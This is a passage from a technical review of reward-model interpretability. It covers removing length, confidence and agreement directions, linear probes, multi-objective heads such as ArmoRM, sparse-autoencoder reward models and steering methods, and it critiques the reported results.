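A related test suggests that full nulling can be too strong. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and whether it got the question right. Nulling the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of each component in Skywork-Llama-8B left it at 0.35. A team should therefore choose the nulling strength for each model on held-out data.

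### Accuracy, scale and choosing among 64 answers

Fein and colleagues checked for side effects with RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones. Nulling length lowered mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points and Skywork-Llama-8B gained 0.1. Their statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, but that margin is generous because the top five models on the leaderboard differ by only about 5 points.

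Nulling a direction can also change the scale of the rewards while barely affecting accuracy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, nulling the position directions lowered accuracy only from 85.4% to 85.3%, but it reduced the average reward gap between good and bad answers from 10.7 to 6.9. During reinforcement learning, shrinking every reward difference by that factor would be like raising β by about half, so the chatbot would stay closer to its starting point. A team that nulls a direction should therefore check the size of the rewards and adjust β if necessary.

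On the same benchmark, nulling length reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and answer length from 0.611 to 0.067. In the other four models the correlation rose, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues expected this, because these models had penalised long maths answers and nulling removes the penalty. But these models already favoured longer answers on RewardBench 2 before nulling, so nulling a direction fitted on maths questions strengthened that preference. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much better the longer answers are.

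These correlations also pool answers to different prompts, although preference training doesn't determine the level of the reward for each prompt. In best-of-64 selection, a chatbot writes 64 answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. We can avoid the problem by computing the correlation with length among those 64 answers.

On 807 held-out maths questions, nulling reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval, the average correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a length-adjusted comparison, the answers chosen after nulling beat those chosen before in 51% to 54% of cases for four models, but in only 46% for the AllenAI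 model.

For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues fitted new directions using the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 other prompts. They didn't hold quality fixed in these pairs. If the longer answers were also more complete, the direction partly represents completeness, and removing it could make the choices worse. This might explain the AllenAI result, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

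Better benchmark scores still don't show that a bias was removed without harm. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example in which the reward is length + confidence + quality, and only quality matters to the user. The starting chatbot's answers have normally distributed features, each with variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between length and quality. Removing length from the reward changes the average quality of the ideally trained chatbot by −ρ/β, so quality rises if longer answers tend to be worse and falls if they tend to be better. The benchmark contains the same answers in both cases, so no score computed from it can distinguish them, even with perfect knowledge of quality.

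### Is agreement one direction?

All five reward models sometimes favoured a wrong answer because the user had suggested it. This happened on 24% to 63% of the questions that they answered correctly without a suggestion. Fein and colleagues fitted a direction for agreement and nulled it. They measured harmful agreement, where the user misleads a model that was right, and useful agreement, where the user corrects a model that was wrong.

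Averaged over the five models and four datasets, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38%, but useful agreement fell from 51% to 27%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful signals for a linear edit.

Losing useful agreement along with harmful agreement is not evidence of a non-linear representation, because a perfectly linear one would produce the same trade-off. Suppose that, without counting agreement with the user, a reward model scores one answer higher than another by a margin m, and that agreement adds s to an answer's reward. If the user suggests the lower-scoring answer, the model switches to it when s is greater than m. The switch is harmful if the original ranking was right and useful if it was wrong. Nulling agreement sets s to zero and stops both kinds of switch. Keeping only the useful ones would require information about when the original ranking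 was wrong.

Under this simple account, though, both rates should fall close to zero. Skywork-Qwen-8B comes closest on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, where harmful agreement fell from 37% to 16% and useful agreement from 57% to 17%. The AllenAI model fits this account badly. On multiple-choice maths, its useful agreement fell from 96% to 28%, but its harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%. The fitted direction may also have contained some of the model's judgement of correctness, which would happen if the users' guesses in the contrast pairs were right more often than the alternatives. A team could avoid this by making half the guesses right and half wrong, with equally plausible alternatives.

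The appendix gives two interpretations of the low AUCs for sycophancy. According to the caption of the results table, agreeing with a right user and agreeing with a wrong one share a direction. According to the text, the results are consistent with "redundant or multi-pathway encoding". The caption's explanation is simpler. If the hidden state encodes only that the answer agrees with the user, a probe can't detect whether the user was right. The text's explanation is based partly on AUCs that fell below 0.5 after one direction was removed, but noise in small samples could also have caused this.

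Neither interpretation follows from this experiment, because every example is an answer that agrees with the user. To decide whether the answer is correct, the probe has to decide whether the user was right. The user's guess is part of the prompt, so the probe has to do this across different prompts. Preference training never compares answers to different prompts, so a reward model could rank answers well within each prompt and still fail this test.

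A direct test would fit one direction for agreement against disagreement using only prompts where the user is right, and another using only prompts where the user is wrong. If the cosine between them is near 1 and each also separates agreement from disagreement on the other's prompts, agreement has one direction. If both directions work but point different ways, the direction for agreement depends on context. Agreeing makes the answer correct when the user is right and incorrect when the user is wrong, so correctness would push the two directions apart. Averaging them with equal weight cancels this effect if correctness has the same direction in both sets.

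Other studies suggest that the representation of agreement is at least partly linear. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* also steers language models against its bias directions, which restores 7–20% of the answers that a misleading cue had changed, compared with under 5% for random directions. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) fits a linear sycophancy probe to a reward model's activations and uses the probe's output as a penalty on the reward. The penalty's strength is adjustable, so a team can decide how much useful agreement to give up.

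### A benchmark of preference dimensions

Contrast pairs test one concept at a time. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce MRMBench, a benchmark that tests six: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier on the final hidden state of each answer's last token. Each concept has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers for training and about 1,000 for testing. The easy version of the benchmark has two classes per concept, such as "succinct" and "verbose", and the hard version has three.

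The table shows accuracy on the easy version for GPM (a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without reward training, and RM-Gemma-2B (a smaller reward model). It also gives the share of training examples in the larger class.

| Concept | Larger class | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPM | RM-Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 53% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
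| Helpfulness | 58% | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 60% | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 68% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 87% | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 75% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | – | 75.2% | 79.6% | 74.4% |

Huo and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states. On the hard version, GPM also averaged 67.0%, compared with 62.0% for the language model. But many of the scores may reflect guessing. A reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA scored within 0.2 points of RM-Gemma-2B on all six concepts, and many other models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity or 82.2% on verbosity. These matches probably arose because the classifiers almost always chose the larger class. If so, guessing this way averages about 74.4%, and the only large gain in the table is for harmlessness.

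MRMBench gives little evidence that verbosity can be read from a reward model's representations, even though Fein and colleagues separated padded from concise answers almost perfectly. Their padded answers were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, whereas a rating of "verbose" in MRMBench depends on how much detail the question needs. The MRMBench classifiers may also have been undertrained. Each was trained for one pass over its data, about 115 steps for verbosity, at a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. Reporting AUC or the accuracy within each class would help distinguish poor representations from poor classifiers.

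MRMBench scores predicted chatbot quality. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each to train a chatbot. For each concept, the correlation between probe accuracy and the chatbot's win rate on that concept was above 0.8. But more preference data could improve both probe accuracy and win rates, so these correlations don't show that better hidden states caused the better chatbots.

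### Errors to avoid

**Confounded pairs.** In the uncertainty pairs, the hedged answer is seven words longer than the direct one, so the fitted direction may include some length. A team can check this by adding seven neutral words to the direct answers and seeing whether p·h changes. Using one language model to write all the padded answers could also mix length with that model's style. Natural preference data are more confounded because the preferred answer may be both longer and more confident, as Liu and colleagues point out. If the hedged answers all use a fixed phrase, the direction may respond to those words and not to uncertainty in general. Fein and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5.1 to rate 257 pairs of RewardBench 2 answers where nulling had changed the model's choice. The newly preferred answers expressed more uncertainty, 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale, so the direction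 did generalise beyond the phrase.

A probe can learn to predict a concept that the reward model doesn't itself compute. With 500 examples and 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels, so high accuracy on the training examples isn't evidence that the model represents the concept. Accuracy on held-out data can also mislead, because a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples may learn to combine simple cues, such as vocabulary and formatting, into a prediction of helpfulness that the reward model never makes. Training the same probe on shuffled labels checks for memorisation. Training it on word counts shows how well simple cues predict the labels, and training it on the original language model's activations shows how well the labels could be predicted before reward training.

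Huo and colleagues also try to identify which concepts a reward model relies on when scoring a particular answer. For each concept, they group the hidden states of rated answers into clusters and measure the distance from the new answer's hidden state to the centre of each cluster. They interpret a short distance as strong reliance on that concept. But moving the hidden state h orthogonally to the reward weight vector w changes these distances without changing the reward, so the distances can't measure reliance. They may still be useful for spotting unfamiliar answers. When Huo and colleagues ignored the rewards of answers far from every centre during reinforcement learning, the chatbot's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random.

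We can calculate directly how much the reward model uses a probe direction p in the final hidden state h. If p has unit length and w is the reward head's weight vector, then (w·p)(p·h) is the part of the reward that comes from h's component along p. How much this term varies among answers to the same prompt shows how much p affects their ranking. If p was fitted on pairs in which the concept is confounded with another feature, the term measures the effect of the mixture. Earlier layers have no such formula, so testing whether the model uses a direction there requires an intervention.

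## Splitting a reward into named parts

The term (w·p)(p·h) gives the share of a reward that comes from one direction. An auditor would rather have the whole reward as a sum of such terms, each with a name such as "safety" or "verbosity". One way to get this is with labelled heads, where engineers fit a separate output to people's or a language model's ratings of each quality. This works if each quality is linearly readable from h. Another way is with sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of directions without labels that people then name. This works if h is close to a sum of concept vectors. Garg and colleagues call these two conditions linear accessibility and linear representation, respectively.

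### Nineteen labelled outputs

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, the 19-objective model mentioned earlier. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that already had Bradley–Terry training, then used ordinary linear regression to predict 19 ratings from the 4,096 coordinates of h at the answer's last token, so that rᵢ = wᵢ·h for objective i. Each labelled output is therefore a linear probe on a finished reward model, and the ratings did not affect the network's hidden states.

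The ratings come from eight datasets. In HelpSteer, 200 annotators in the United States rated five objectives (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated another five. The remaining nine are safety, five aspects of computer code and three scores for general quality. Most answers have ratings from only one dataset, and the regression ignores missing ratings, so each output is trained almost entirely on one dataset. The code readability output still gives a score for a poem, even though its training data provides no basis for one.

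ArmoRM has two outputs for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the two groups of raters who scored helpfulness followed different instructions. A label such as "helpfulness" therefore means helpfulness as one group of raters judged it on one kind of answer.

### A reward direction for each prompt

Ranking answers requires a single number, and a fixed average of the 19 outputs would give safety the same weight for a question about explosives as for a question about algebra. ArmoRM instead has a gating network, a small nonlinear network whose input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Its outputs are 19 weights g₁(x), …, g₁₉(x), which are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

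R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) r′ᵢ(x, y),

where r′ᵢ is objective i after a correction for verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept everything else frozen.

They added the correction r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity because most objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. They chose λᵢ so that r′ᵢ has zero rank correlation with the verbosity output on UltraFeedback. In terms of weight vectors, w′ᵢ = wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity. The team removing length could apply this edit directly to the head, but a score with zero correlation over the whole dataset can still correlate strongly with verbosity among the answers to each prompt. Actual length can also still affect the score, because the verbosity output only predicts ratings.

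Substituting the weight vectors into the formula for R gives

R(x, y) = w(x)·h(x, y), with w(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) w′ᵢ.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM's reward is linear in h, but the reward direction changes from prompt to prompt, so ArmoRM has no single w. Suppose answer A scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With gate weights of 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness, A gets 0.92 and B gets 0.45. With the weights reversed, A gets 0.28 and B gets 0.85.

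Because w(x) depends on the prompt, nulling a unit vector p changes the reward by −(w(x)·p)(p·h), so an edit that has no effect on maths prompts may change the reward on medical ones. Nadaf found small cosines between concept directions and ArmoRM's reward direction, using the plain average of the 19 weight vectors as the reward direction. ArmoRM would use that average only if the gate weighted all objectives equally and there were no verbosity correction. A team should compute w(x) for the prompts it cares about and report how much the cosine varies.

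On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the original Bradley–Terry model scored 83.6 and ArmoRM scored 89.0. On difficult chat questions, the score rose from 65.1 to 76.8. The two models have the same hidden states, so the original reward direction didn't use all the useful information in h. This is further evidence that the hidden states don't collapse completely onto a line. If they did, the gate could only keep or reverse the original ranking of each prompt's answers. The new preference data for the gate probably helped too, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the 19 ratings.

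### Checking what a labelled output measures

Swapping the names of two outputs wouldn't change any reward, so benchmark accuracy doesn't test whether the names are correct. Wang and colleagues evaluated only the combined score. Anyone using the separate outputs for an audit has to check them first, starting with whether each name is matched to the right row of the weight matrix.

Overall preference data is a poor test of whether a reward model's verbosity output measures verbosity. If annotators prefer concise answers, an accurate verbosity output will score the rejected answer higher most of the time and look worse than chance. A better test is whether the output separates two answers to the same prompt that differ clearly in rated verbosity and hardly at all in other ratings. The test should include all 19 outputs, because if the helpfulness output differs just as much between the two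 answers, neither name is specific.

Some tempting checks can't fail, or measure something else:

- Training a linear probe to predict an output from h will succeed even if the output is meaningless, because the output is a linear function of h by construction.
- Finding that two weight vectors are at right angles doesn't show that the outputs are independent. The covariance of two outputs is wᵢᵀΣwⱼ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. With weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs are simply the two coordinates of h, and if those have a correlation of 0.9, so do the outputs.
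- A high correlation between two outputs doesn't show that either is wrong. Helpful answers are usually correct, so accurate outputs for the two should be correlated in ordinary data.

### From a dictionary to a sum of rewards

Labelled outputs cover only the qualities that someone thought to rate. A sparse autoencoder looks for parts without such a list. Its encoder turns h into a long list of activations z₁, …, z_M, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h from feature vectors f₁, …, f_M:

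h = c + z₁f₁ + … + z_M f_M + e.

Here c is a constant vector and e is the reconstruction error. Training makes e small while limiting how many activations are nonzero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. If h is the state that a scalar head multiplies, taking the inner product with w gives

r = Σ zᵢ(w·fᵢ) + w·e + constant.

Feature i contributes its activation zᵢ times w·fᵢ, the inner product of its direction fᵢ with the reward direction w. If a feature for apologies has zᵢ = 3 and w·fᵢ = −0.2, it lowers the answer's reward by 0.6 points. The constant term in the reward cancels when we compare two answers.

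The error term doesn't cancel, and it can be large even when the overall reconstruction error is small. Suppose h has variance 99 along a direction for topic and variance 1 along w, and the dictionary reconstructs topic perfectly but captures nothing along w. The reconstruction then explains 99% of the variance in h and none of the variance in the reward. So a team should report how well Σ zᵢ(w·fᵢ) reproduces the model's ranking of answers to the same prompt, as well as the usual reconstruction error.

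The formula is exact only at the last layer. For an autoencoder at an earlier layer, we can replace w with the gradient of the reward with respect to h. That gives the effect of small changes in each activation, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the terms may not add up to the reward.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

The features in a dictionary may not be the ones the network computes with. One reason is that when a dictionary has more vectors than dimensions, the same state can be split into features in several ways. Let the feature vectors be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let w = (1, −1). The state h = (1, 1) has reward 0. We can split it into the first feature, which contributes +1, and the second, which contributes −1, or treat it as the third feature alone, which contributes 0. The autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it produces the second split, but the network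 may not necessarily use as few features as possible.

Another reason is that a dictionary can fit hidden states that have no direction for the concept we want. Model B, whose four hidden states are the corners of a square, has no direction for formality. A dictionary with one feature per corner reconstructs every state and its contribution to the reward exactly, using a single active feature each time. The features represent "good and formal", "good and informal" and so on. Two features therefore represent formality, rather than a single direction, so steering or nulling along one vector still fails.

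If a sparse dictionary reconstructs h well, sums of its vectors fit the hidden states, but the model may not use each feature. As with a probe direction, showing that the model uses a feature requires an intervention, whose effect is compared with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

Work of this kind on reward models began with small experiments. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on rewards that Pythia language models with 70 and 410 million parameters had learned during RLHF. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied them to a 7-billion-parameter preference model and looked for the features that raised or lowered the reward most. One commenter on the post found the features superficial, citing a penalty on web addresses as an example. According to another comment, sparse autoencoders can also help check contrast pairs. Shortening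 an answer may also remove its final punctuation, for example, and the autoencoder can show that a second feature affecting the reward has changed. The team studying length could check its padded answers this way.

Three later systems use dictionaries in different ways:

| System | Source of the dictionary | What happens to the network | How it produces a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | A reward model, three quarters of the way through | Unchanged while features are studied | The original later layers and scalar head |
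| SARM | A language model, halfway through | Preference training changes the earlier layers; the later ones are removed | A weighted sum of feature activations |
| SparseRM | A language model, at a chosen layer | Stays frozen | A small nonlinear network |

### Safety features in a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 comparisons about safety. They then trained an autoencoder on the reward models' hidden states, first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

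To find safety features, they added up each feature's activation over all chosen answers (a⁺) and all rejected answers (a⁻), and computed

sᵢ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)/(aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ + C),

where C stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

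The names can still be misleading. Feature 11702 is listed among the features for unsafe behaviour as "harmful or unsafe content", but both the human and the GPT-4o explanations describe text about avoiding harm. In one example, the rejected answer refuses to give video game tips because the game's combat is unsafe. The feature may represent excessive caution, which an auditor who looked only at its name and sign would miss.

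Shi and colleagues scored every comparison by how much more the 32 safety-related features activated per token in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models. The table shows RewardBench scores after reversing 5% of the labels.

| Comparisons reversed | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
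| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Highest score on safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features clearly identify comparisons that matter for safety and not for chat. When GPT-4o-mini chose the comparisons for the smaller model, the safety score barely changed (91.9).

Removing the lowest-scoring comparisons had a much smaller effect. Without the lowest 4%, the safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and to 96.5 in the larger one. Gains of less than 2 points are hard to separate from noise, since reversing a random 0.5% of the labels also raised the smaller model's score, to 93.2.

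Both experiments use the features to sort data for training a new model. A feature could detect safety-related text very well even if the original reward model ignored it. A small steering test in the appendix gives more direct evidence of whether the original model uses a feature. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one safety feature by 5 while the model scored 20 safety comparisons and 20 chat comparisons. The chosen answers' rewards rose by an average of 1.04 for safety and 0.02 for chat. The safety result shows that the later layers respond to this direction. The chat result is less informative because the feature is nearly inactive in chat, so multiplying it by 5 changes little. A more informative test would add the same vector to chat answers and a random vector of equal length to safety answers.

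### Building the dictionary into the model

SARM avoids the error term by changing the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder halfway through a Llama 3 language model, on about a billion tokens of general text. They removed the later layers and the decoder, and put a linear head directly on the feature activations:

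r = Σ zᵢwᵢ.

They then trained the earlier layers and the head on 80,000 preference comparisons, keeping the encoder frozen. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 features and at most 192 are active, so every reward is an exact sum of at most 192 terms.

The sum is exact by design, so it is not evidence that ordinary reward models work this way or that the language model's features survived preference training. That training changed the layers below the encoder, and no reconstruction loss kept the activations faithful to h or to their old meanings. However, Zhang and colleagues named the features after training, by giving GPT-4o the texts that activated them. Some names still seem to fit only some of those texts. The feature "ethical considerations" is active on warnings about asking for sensitive information, but also on "If you have any other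 questions or requests, feel free to ask".

On RewardBench 2, this version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters and 66.5 for ArmoRM. The versions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2. The largest version scored 68.4 with a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, so the pretrained dictionary seems to help, though most of the accuracy doesn't depend on it. There is no comparison with an ordinary scalar head trained the same way on the same half of the network, which would measure how much interpretability reduces accuracy.

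We can change SARM's preferences by changing a weight. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed. Multiplying wᵢ by a constant m changes the reward by exactly (m − 1)wᵢzᵢ, so the result shows that the feature is active mainly on preferred answers to safety questions, even in data that wasn't used to select it. A team could set the weight of a verbosity feature to zero in the same way. Other features may also encode length, so the team would then need to check whether rewards still correlate with length among answers to the same prompt.

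### Borrowed dictionaries

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and leaves the language models frozen. It selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. A small nonlinear network takes the inner products of h with these 256 feature vectors and learns to score answers from about 1,000 examples per task. Because the network is nonlinear, the score is not a sum of named parts, even though the inputs have names. These inner products also pick up interference from other features, as in the earlier example with length and correctness.

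The table gives accuracy with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, on two safety datasets and one on truthfulness.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

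Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, so high accuracy alone is little evidence that the dictionary found the right features. The whole hidden state did at least as well. But when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a chatbot, the selected directions produced chatbots that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. They attribute this gain to features that generalize better to text unlike the training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders to isolate features that predict preferences but become unreliable when someone rewords the text.

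Of the three systems, only SAFER was used to examine the hidden states of a trained reward model. Shi and colleagues didn't compare that model with the language model it started from, so its safety features could have come from the language model or appeared during reward training. A direct test would be to train an autoencoder on the starting language model and apply it unchanged to the reward model. If the reconstruction error stays low and each feature is still active on the same texts, the language model's features have survived reward training. Liu and colleagues rely on a similar transfer when they apply autoencoders trained on base Gemma models to the instruction-tuned versions, but instruction tuning keeps the softmax head.

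Some methods produce readable parts without assuming anything about a reward model's hidden states. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses sparse autoencoders to describe what annotators preferred in a dataset. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a written rubric. A team could use either method to look for a length preference even if the model has no direction for length.

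## Steering, patching and editing a reward model

Steering a language model toward French should change the language of its output but not the topic. We can check for side effects by seeing whether the probabilities of unrelated tokens change. A reward model outputs one number, so its output can't show which concepts an intervention has changed. There is now a theory of how to steer models with softmax heads with the fewest side effects, and applying it to a scalar head shows what that head lacks.

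### Steering a softmax with few side effects

Call the softmax's normalising term A(h) = log Σ exp(u_y·h). Its gradient is

φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) u_y,

which is the average of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use φ as a second coordinate system. Under the diversity condition, h and φ determine each other, so either one specifies the next-token distribution. A straight line in one system is usually a curve in the other.

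A probe vector q belongs to the second system. Probe vectors and hidden states transform differently under a change of coordinates. Token vectors transform like probe vectors, and so does φ, which is an average of token vectors. Adding q to φ therefore gives the same result in any coordinates, but adding q to h, as ordinary steering does, doesn't. Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which replaces h with the hidden state h′ that satisfies φ(h′) = φ(h) + tq.

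Suppose "He is my" can continue with "father", "mother" or "friend", whose token vectors are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At h = (−2, 1), their probabilities are 72%, 1% and 27%. We want to steer from male to female with q = (1, 0). Adding 2q to h gives (0, 1), where "father" and "mother" are at 21% each and "friend" rises to 58%. In this example, φ is (P("mother") − P("father"), P("friend")), so adding a multiple of q to φ moves probability from "father" to "mother" and keeps "friend" at 27%. Halfway along this path, h is about (0, −0.3).

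The theorem behind the method concerns all hidden states with the same probe reading, q·h = c. Among these, dual steering finds the one whose next-token distribution is closest to the original in KL divergence. To see why, write the divergence from the starting state h₀ as

A(h) − A(h₀) − φ(h₀)·(h − h₀).

The gradient of the divergence with respect to h is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the minimum, no small change to h that keeps q·h fixed can reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be a multiple of q.

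This minimises the total change, including the change we want. To show that it also minimises the side effects, Park and colleagues assume that every word pair for the concept splits its probability in the same proportion, and that the probe reading alone determines this proportion. The intended part of the change is then the same for every state with q·h = c, so the smallest total change also has the smallest side effects. The second assumption doesn't hold exactly, because the concept was less probable on the dual steering paths than in natural texts with the same probe reading.

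In practice, dual steering takes many small steps. Each step Δh solves (C + εI)Δh = q, up to scale, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The small εI term is needed because C is nearly singular when the model puts almost all its probability on a few tokens.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B, with verb forms and English–French pairs as the concepts, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images and has a softmax over images instead of tokens. Both dual and ordinary steering brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering changed the unrelated outputs less. For example, as ordinary steering moved the caption "a photo of one cat" toward dogs, an image of a cat and a dog together became the most probable image partway through. Ordinary steering changed unrelated outputs less when the added vector was a difference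 of mean hidden states. For several concepts the divergence was then small, although the ranking of those outputs could still change a lot.

These experiments steer only the final layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers, where the change in output from a small push δ is measured as ½δᵀGδ. Here G = JᵀCJ, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the earlier one. The paper compares methods at the same change in the target concept, using three verb forms. Adding a difference of means disturbed unrelated tokens more than the *FishBack* method did, by a median factor of 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 in Qwen3-8B, but it disturbed them less in about 30% of cases. Three quarters of the way through the two larger models, correcting for G no longer gave a significant advantage over steering along the probe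 direction.

### The scalar case

For a sigmoid head, p = σ(w·h + b), the normalising term is log(1 + exp(w·h + b)). Its gradient with respect to h is pw, and its matrix of second derivatives is

C = p(1 − p) w wᵀ.

The same matrix applies to a Bradley–Terry reward model when we push the hidden state of one answer in a pair and p is the probability that this answer wins. A small push δ then changes the preference by a KL divergence of about ½p(1 − p)(w·δ)². The matrix w wᵀ has rank one, so any push orthogonal to w has a measured cost of zero, however large it is. (If we add the same vector to the last hidden states of both answers, the two rewards change equally and the preference doesn't change at all. Steering the last layer of a reward model by a fixed vector therefore can't correct a ranking.)

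Dual steering breaks down here. Every value of φ is a multiple of w, so φ doesn't determine h, and φ + tq is a possible value only if q is parallel to w. The small-step version still runs, because εI makes the equation solvable. Its solution is proportional to

q − k(w·q)w, where k = p(1 − p)/(ε + p(1 − p)‖w‖²).

As ε shrinks, k approaches 1/‖w‖², and the step becomes the probe vector with its component along w removed. The code returns a vector that changes the probe reading but not the reward, and it reports no side effects.

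The earlier example with length and correctness shows how wrong this can be. An answer with length L and correctness C has hidden state (L + C, C) and reward L + C, and the probe vector for length is (1, −1). Removing the component along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, −1). Adding this vector gives (L + C, C − 1), the hidden state of an answer one unit longer and one unit less correct. The reward hasn't changed, so the KL divergence is zero, even though the state now represents a worse answer.

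At an earlier layer, the matrix G is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to that layer's hidden state. G again has rank one for each answer, but g can differ between answers, so the average of G over many answers can have a higher rank. This average shows which directions affect the score for some answers in the data, but we still can't use it to determine whether a given change in score came from length or correctness.

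Comparing rank alone exaggerates the contrast with a language model. In the early and middle layers of their two 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues found that G for a single text had a median effective rank below about eight of 4,096 dimensions (0.2%). Their approximation kept at most 50 dimensions. The larger advantage of a softmax is that its outputs are words, so if steering for gender makes "friend" more probable, we know what went wrong.

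### Substitutes for the missing measure

One substitute is to score answers for which the edit should make no difference. RM-Bench, a test for style bias in reward models, has three splits. In the Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate formatting, in the Hard split the incorrect answer does, and in the Normal split both have the same formatting. An edit that removes only a preference for elaborate formatting should lower accuracy on Easy, raise it on Hard and leave it unchanged on Normal.

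*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two edits to the early layers of six Llama-based reward models, using RM-Bench. Both edits use 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. The first edit subtracts the average difference between the hidden states for the Markdown and plain-text versions at each edited layer. The second runs the hidden states through published sparse autoencoders and sets the ten features most associated with formatting to zero. The table gives accuracy for Skywork-Reward.

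| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |

Across the six models, the feature edit raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Easy by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0, which is close to the ideal pattern. Subtracting the average difference reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that formatting is entangled with quality and that a sparse decomposition is necessary.

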